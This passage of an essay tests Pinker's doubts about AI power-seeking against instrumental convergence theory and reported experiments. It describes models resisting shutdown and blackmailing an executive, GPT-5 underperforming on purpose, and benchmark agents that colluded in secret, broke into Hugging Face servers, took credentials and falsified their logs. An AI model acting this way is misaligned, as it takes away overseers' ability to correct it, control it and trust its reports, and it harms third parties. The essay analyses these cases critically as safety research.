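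Pinker has a better reply in the case of language models, because developers train them to follow instructions as people intend them. He joked that only in a television comedy would a robot respond to "Kill the light" by shooting it, and today's chatbots support his point. Their training teaches them what people mean and also rewards them for acting accordingly. This makes Pinker's optimism more reasonable, but intelligence without such training would not guarantee that a model does what people intend.

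His remark about sane engineers is true and does not help much. The engineer in Russell's example asked for coffee.

Giving a system several goals does not remove its need for means either. A robot that has to fetch coffee, clean the floor and water the plants has three reasons to stay on instead of one. A goal that conflicts with taking power does help. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, observes that money would serve many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. This is the strongest form of Pinker's argument, but it depends on the system having such a goal and giving it enough weight when there is a lot to gain by ignoring it.

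Accepting shutdown is a goal of that kind, and it is hard to specify. Suppose that all four values in the earlier example lie between 0 and 1, and a designer adds a bonus of 1 to shutdown. The agent will never resist shutdown, but it will never do any work either, because switching itself off is always its best option. The designer could instead pay the bonus only when a person presses the off button. If the bonus is too small, the agent has a reason to stop people from pressing the button, and if it is too large, the agent has a reason to provoke somebody into pressing it. Nate Soares and his co-authors described this difficulty in 2015. It shows that a designer can include a safeguard and still get it wrong, though not that safeguards are impossible.

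LeCun expected control to be easier than this because people could modify a machine's objective directly, which they cannot do with a child or a corporation. That would be an advantage, but today's language models have no written objective that an engineer could edit.

Pinker would say that this is what testing is for. In the 2019 debate, LeCun mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, as an example of people changing an objective quickly when problems appear. Russell took this as proof that competent engineers had given the wrong objective to a system that reaches billions of people. Both points are fair, since Facebook made the mistake and then corrected it. It could correct the mistake because the software did nothing to prevent it from doing so. Testing and repair will keep working for as long as AI systems do nothing to prevent correction.

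### Philosophical criticism

Gallow tests instrumental convergence on an imaginary superintelligence called Sia, whose desires are a random sample of all possible desires. He argues that Bostrom is too quick to infer that Sia would pursue whatever is useful to her. A billion dollars would help Gallow with his own aims, but he is unlikely to go after it, because trying would take time and might fail. And if Sia only wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources would delay her.

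The shutdown example leaves out costs like these. If resisting shutdown costs the agent 0.25, and all four values again lie between 0 and 1, staying on is best about half the time instead of three quarters of the time.

Gallow does find that random desires would make Sia more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance, preserve her present desires, or give her more choices later. The last of these leanings resembles the tendency in Turner's theorem, but Gallow denies that it amounts to self-preservation. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same decision again. Roulette opens up more plans, so with random desires she is more likely to choose it. Gallow concludes that these leanings "at best weakly support" Bostrom's expectation of catastrophe.

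Gallow told readers who criticised a draft of *Instrumental Convergence?* that they should object to how he assigns probabilities to desires, and asked what they would use instead. He assumes that how much Sia, his hypothetical agent, likes one possible world reveals nothing about how much she likes any other, so she is as likely to want a website up on Monday and down on Tuesday as up on both days. A decent answer is that the goals people give AI systems are more orderly. They usually specify a result but not how to reach it, and money, computing capacity and time are repeatedly useful for such goals. But this answer no longer assumes that goals are random, so Pinker can reply that people tend to choose goals they find acceptable.

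Gallow finds the preservation of desires the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. If Sia keeps her desires, she will later choose what she now likes best, whereas with new desires she might choose something else. Gallow notes that she may therefore be unlikely to let people shut her down to change her desires. This counts against Pinker's confidence in testing and repair, which requires systems that let people change their goals.

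Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. They may be right about what rationality requires, but an agent that ranks its actions by how well they serve its present goal will still often rank keeping that goal above losing it, which is enough to cause trouble for its designers.

Other critics doubt the concepts involved. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's case needs an account of what "promoting" a goal means. A simple account is enough for Russell's robot, because pressing the button raises the probability of coffee. *Against Instrumental Convergence*, a forum essay, rejects the assumption that agents must have goals at all, and holds that most possible minds are not maximisers in the usual sense. This returns to argument A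 and is a fair warning against treating every AI system as a perfect maximiser. But an agent can have a use for money or a working server without maximising anything.

Thorstad is more concerned with how much power an agent would seek. Most people pursue money by working for it, few rob banks, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. To support the fear of takeover, a theorem would have to show that many agents would pursue some goal so far that humanity permanently lost control. Turner's theorem shows at most that agents tend to keep their options open.

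Thorstad also argues that the count of outcomes is too easy to manipulate. He imagines replacing shutdown with Dreamland, a large set of harmless states that an agent can move among but never leave. If Dreamland contributes ten outcomes to the earlier example and the outside world still contributes three, the probability that staying outside is best is only 3/13. By Turner's reasoning, most agents would enter Dreamland, so designers would have an easy way to make them safe.

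A natural reply is that an agent with a job to do in the outside world would not care how many sheep it could count. Thorstad is largely sympathetic to this reply, but he points out that it relies on what agents value instead of on counting. He is right, and the theorem is weaker evidence for the danger than it first appears. This does not affect Russell's argument, which never relied on counting. An agent that has to keep a website online does as badly in Dreamland as it does when switched off.

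No theorem shows that this leads to seeking total power, and the informal argument that it does is about security. If an agent has an open-ended goal, people are a threat to it for as long as they are able to stop it. Pinker's example of Switzerland, which is secure without conquering anyone, is a good reason to doubt that an agent would have to wipe people out. It is less reassuring about whether people would stay in control, because nobody could switch off an AI system that was as hard to conquer as Switzerland.

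## What AI agents have been observed to do

In 2022, Ethan Perez and his co-authors found that larger language models more often gave answers expressing a desire to acquire resources and keep their current goals. A model can give such answers without pursuing any goal, so researchers began to put models in situations where they could act.

### The blackmail test

Anthropic published the best-known of these tests, *Agentic Misalignment*, in June 2025. Its researchers set up sixteen models from several companies as email assistants at fictional firms, typically with an assigned goal such as promoting American industrial competitiveness. In one scenario, the emails showed that an executive planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

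The blackmail looks like the behavior of Russell's coffee robot, but models still resorted to it when Anthropic ran a version in which the replacement model would share the old one's goal. The old model then had little need to survive for its goal to be pursued, so instrumental convergence does not explain that result well. The models may have misread the situation, or they may have been continuing a familiar kind of story in which a threatened machine fights back.

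The scenario read like a story, and a network that has learned to predict thrillers could easily continue it with blackmail. Anthropic acknowledged that it had ruled out gentler options, and that placing the executive's affair next to the shutdown plan may have hinted that the model should use it. But Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that the situation was a test. If it had just been playing along with an obvious test, one would expect more blackmail when it wrote that it was being tested.

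Anthropic said at the time that it was "not aware of instances" of such behaviour in real use. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reproduces the statement.

### The shutdown tests

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit, used a less dramatic scenario, which makes their results easier to interpret. Thirteen models were given a list of maths problems to solve and ran a command to get each one. Partway through, they received a message that their next request would run a script to switch them off. Schlatter and colleagues counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) examines these results closely.

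The researchers then told the models, in the user's prompt, to comply with shutdown. GPT-5's rate of resisting shutdown fell to 0% and o3's to 2%, but Grok 4's fell only to 72%. Grok 4's rate was 67% when the researchers explained that the instruction applied even if shutdown interrupted the task, and 2% when they told it that the instruction "should take priority over literally any other instruction".

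The simplest explanation is that the models treated shutdown as an obstacle to finishing their task. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found more support for this in 2025. When they told three leading models exactly how to shut down, the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they explained the shutdown by saying that a more capable system would replace the models and the models would cease to exist. A system that valued its own survival should have resisted harder after being told that.

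Thorstad doubts that we can learn much about catastrophe from the results, because the test used a single harmless task and, he argues, the problem lay largely with Grok 4, which already had a poor reputation for safety. But Grok 4 stood out only in the runs with an explicit instruction to comply. Without that instruction, o3 and GPT-5 resisted shutdown at much the same rate. Pinker could fairly point out that adding a sentence or two nearly fixed the problem, but a safeguard is poor if it depends on the user remembering to add them.

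Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, observed behavior closer to what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. In *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, GPT-5 sometimes deliberately did badly on a test to keep abilities it needed for a long-term goal, though it behaved deceptively less often than o3. Apollo used prompts of the form "Your only goal is X" and found that goals in the prompt had a large effect on deception. A careless customer can therefore give a model a single overriding goal through the prompt, even if no engineer built it to have one.

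### Doubts about staged tests

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, compares research on AI "scheming" to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Many of the ape researchers had read too much into a few striking anecdotes about animals they had grown attached to. Summerfield and colleagues find similar faults in the AI studies, including reliance on anecdotes, a lack of control conditions, and descriptions that assume human-like motives. The criticism applies more to the blackmail test than to Palisade's, in which the researchers counted a plain behaviour and varied the instructions to see what changed it.

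Newer models have made such tests harder to interpret. OpenAI ran Apollo's tests on a model near the end of a round of reinforcement learning, and found that it often reasoned about how somebody would score it. This reasoning was so elaborate that the researchers struggled to say whether the model thought it was being tested. A model may also recognise a test and wrongly conclude that it must obey a dangerous instruction to pass. Both good and bad behaviour could therefore be attempts to please the tester, so repeating the 2025 tests on a 2026 model would not settle much.

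### The break-in at Hugging Face

The events of July 2026 are better evidence, because nobody designed them to tempt a model into seeking power. OpenAI was measuring its agents' hacking skills with a benchmark called ExploitGym. An agent had to break into a target program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, to prove it had succeeded. It was told that it could use only one specified weakness in the program and that any other route would count as failure. For roughly 30–40% of the targets, it was impossible to get the flag through that weakness, which the benchmark's makers had not intended.

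OpenAI launched tens of thousands of these agents and meant them to work in isolation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated their behavior with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to leave each other messages, and that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days.

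*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by the Redwood investigator, reports that the agents found a method of producing the flag for any task within four hours. They could have submitted those flags for full marks. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym and expected a grader to check how they had obtained the flags, so they spent days looking for ways to make cheating look legitimate, although OpenAI was not running any such check.

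Some agents thought that private data held by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might reveal how the scorer worked. One of them found working credentials on July 10. The next day the agents got into the company's servers, and about 700 eventually took part. Of the 533 that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined.

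METR found that stealing the answers to the benchmark was only part of the motive for the attack. Its investigators had an AI model read the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time and list their reasons, and most had several. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, a column written soon after the news broke, had described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers.

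| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The agents broke into another company's computers to get a passing score, which they wanted, or at least behaved as if they wanted. Nothing in the table resembles a wish to rule. The case is close to that of Russell's robot, except that these agents were real and nobody had to assume they were perfect maximisers.

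The 66 agents interested in infrastructure or credentials matter most for the question of power, because credentials are useful for almost any purpose, while information about the scorer is useful for only one. METR observed that agents often joined the attack without a clear account of how it would help them, hoping to find something useful. Some reasoned that "generic capabilities" would be good for the group. The thesis of instrumental convergence predicts this behavior, in which agents gather means before knowing what they will use them for.

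By July 13 the agents also had administrator credentials for the internal software store through which they had been communicating. METR does not know what, if anything, the agents did with these credentials. OpenAI has said that agents compromised more of its infrastructure after that date, outside the period METR examined. It would now be harder for Pinker to say that no AI program has "made a move toward taking over the lab", although these agents compromised the lab's computers in pursuit of a test score.

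Self-preservation played very little part. Many agents risked their own tasks, or ended their own runs, in experiments that could only benefit the others. One agent considering this wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." This is very unlike the behavior of an alpha male, but it doesn't show that the agents are safe, because an agent working for a group can serve the group by giving up its own run. The group was also more capable than any of its members, and METR thinks it achieved results that even a very long-lived single agent probably could not have.

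Nobody had told the agents to help each other in this way. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents' training had included working with other agents in some settings. That may explain the behaviour, but METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover how it arose.

The agents mostly understood what people wanted and acted against it, so these were not the "elementary blunders" that Pinker finds implausible. They often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and one added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." As exceptions, one agent called the attack malicious and stayed out of it, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data. No agent tried to alert a human. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered doing so.

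The agents also worked on falsifying the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contain such falsifications, and as far as METR could see, all were small tests. The agents reasoned about fooling the automatic scorer, and very rarely about fooling people.

This evidence comes from six days of work at OpenAI's offices, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published account. The investigators could not run the model behind roughly 95% of the agents, a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, even though it was the model behind most of the other agents, and they noticed that it tended to adopt the agents' point of view. The numbers in the table could be off by a fair amount, but the attack itself is not in doubt.

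Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The test instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. To the extent that Claude mistook real computers for simulated ones, it was doing its assigned task on the wrong systems, so the incidents are weak evidence of whether it would seek access nobody had offered.

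### Were these ordinary security failures?

Jerry Kaplan, an entrepreneur and author of books on AI, and Zack Korman, who works in computer security, treat such incidents as ordinary software or security failures. Much of the Hugging Face incident supports this view. OpenAI gave a set of impossible tasks to agents trained to hack, with the usual restrictions on hacking turned off, and let them share software that was not designed to isolate its users from one another. Someone had also left working credentials exposed on the internet. A careful engineer could have prevented the attack without any theory of what motivates machines.

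A security failure explains how the agents got in, but not why hundreds of them kept trying one route after another for days. An ordinary program reports an error and stops when it reaches a closed port. Kaplan and Korman have a stronger case if they mean that the remedy is better engineering, and Pinker would agree with that.

The security researcher Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow, in *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, that OpenAI's announcement was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". He may be right about the announcement, but METR's evidence comes from the agents' transcripts, and a company seeking publicity would not have needed to let outsiders read those.

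### GLM-5.3 and its own training

*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports an early sign of the reasoning a system would need to resist the testing and repair that Pinker relies on. While reading transcripts of routine tests, Højmark and Newman, who work at Apollo Research, noticed that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, occasionally reasoned that its present actions might become training material and so shape later models. Nobody had asked it to, and the tests did not mention training. In some cases it reasoned that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later, and took this into account in deciding what to do.

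In these examples, the model seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted. The worry is that a model with bad goals could reason the same way, behave well during training so that training would not change those goals, and pursue them afterwards. Højmark and Newman suspect that this reasoning came from reinforcement learning, in which models learn to reason carefully about what will earn a reward. They found a pattern of reasoning, but they did not show that the model resists correction.

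### How dangerous the systems are now

Pinker's practical conclusion, that there is little to fear, has some support in the case of present systems. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models probably lack strong hidden abilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It concludes that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

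Their main reason was that the models' capabilities were still limited. They had much less confidence in Anthropic's evidence about what its models are inclined to do, which they called "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was brief and drew only on Anthropic's internal report. The reassurance it offers differs from Pinker's because it weakens as the models become more capable.

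### Which claim each case counts against

The shutdown tests and the Hugging Face break-in both count against the claim that language models have no goals, at least when a program runs them as agents. In both cases, agents got around an obstacle to reach a particular result. The break-in is stronger evidence because the agents kept going for days and changed their methods many times.

It is also the best evidence against the claim that such systems do not seek power, if power includes access sought only as a means to something else. GPT-5's deliberate failures are further evidence against that claim, but they happened in a staged test, and the goals in the prompt did much to bring out such behaviour. The blackmail test is harder to interpret. Threatening an executive is certainly an attempt to gain power over somebody, but models did it even when their goal no longer required it. They may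 have been continuing a kind of story they had learned, which would explain the threats as well as any aim does.

The wishes that language models stated in 2022 don't show whether they have goals or seek power. In Anthropic's four incidents, agents pursued an assigned goal, as any successful agent does. Those incidents don't show whether agents seek power, because the agents were assigned to hack. GLM-5.3's reasoning about its training would be evidence against both of Pinker's claims if it led a model to protect a goal its developers were trying to remove, but Højmark and Newman did not observe that.
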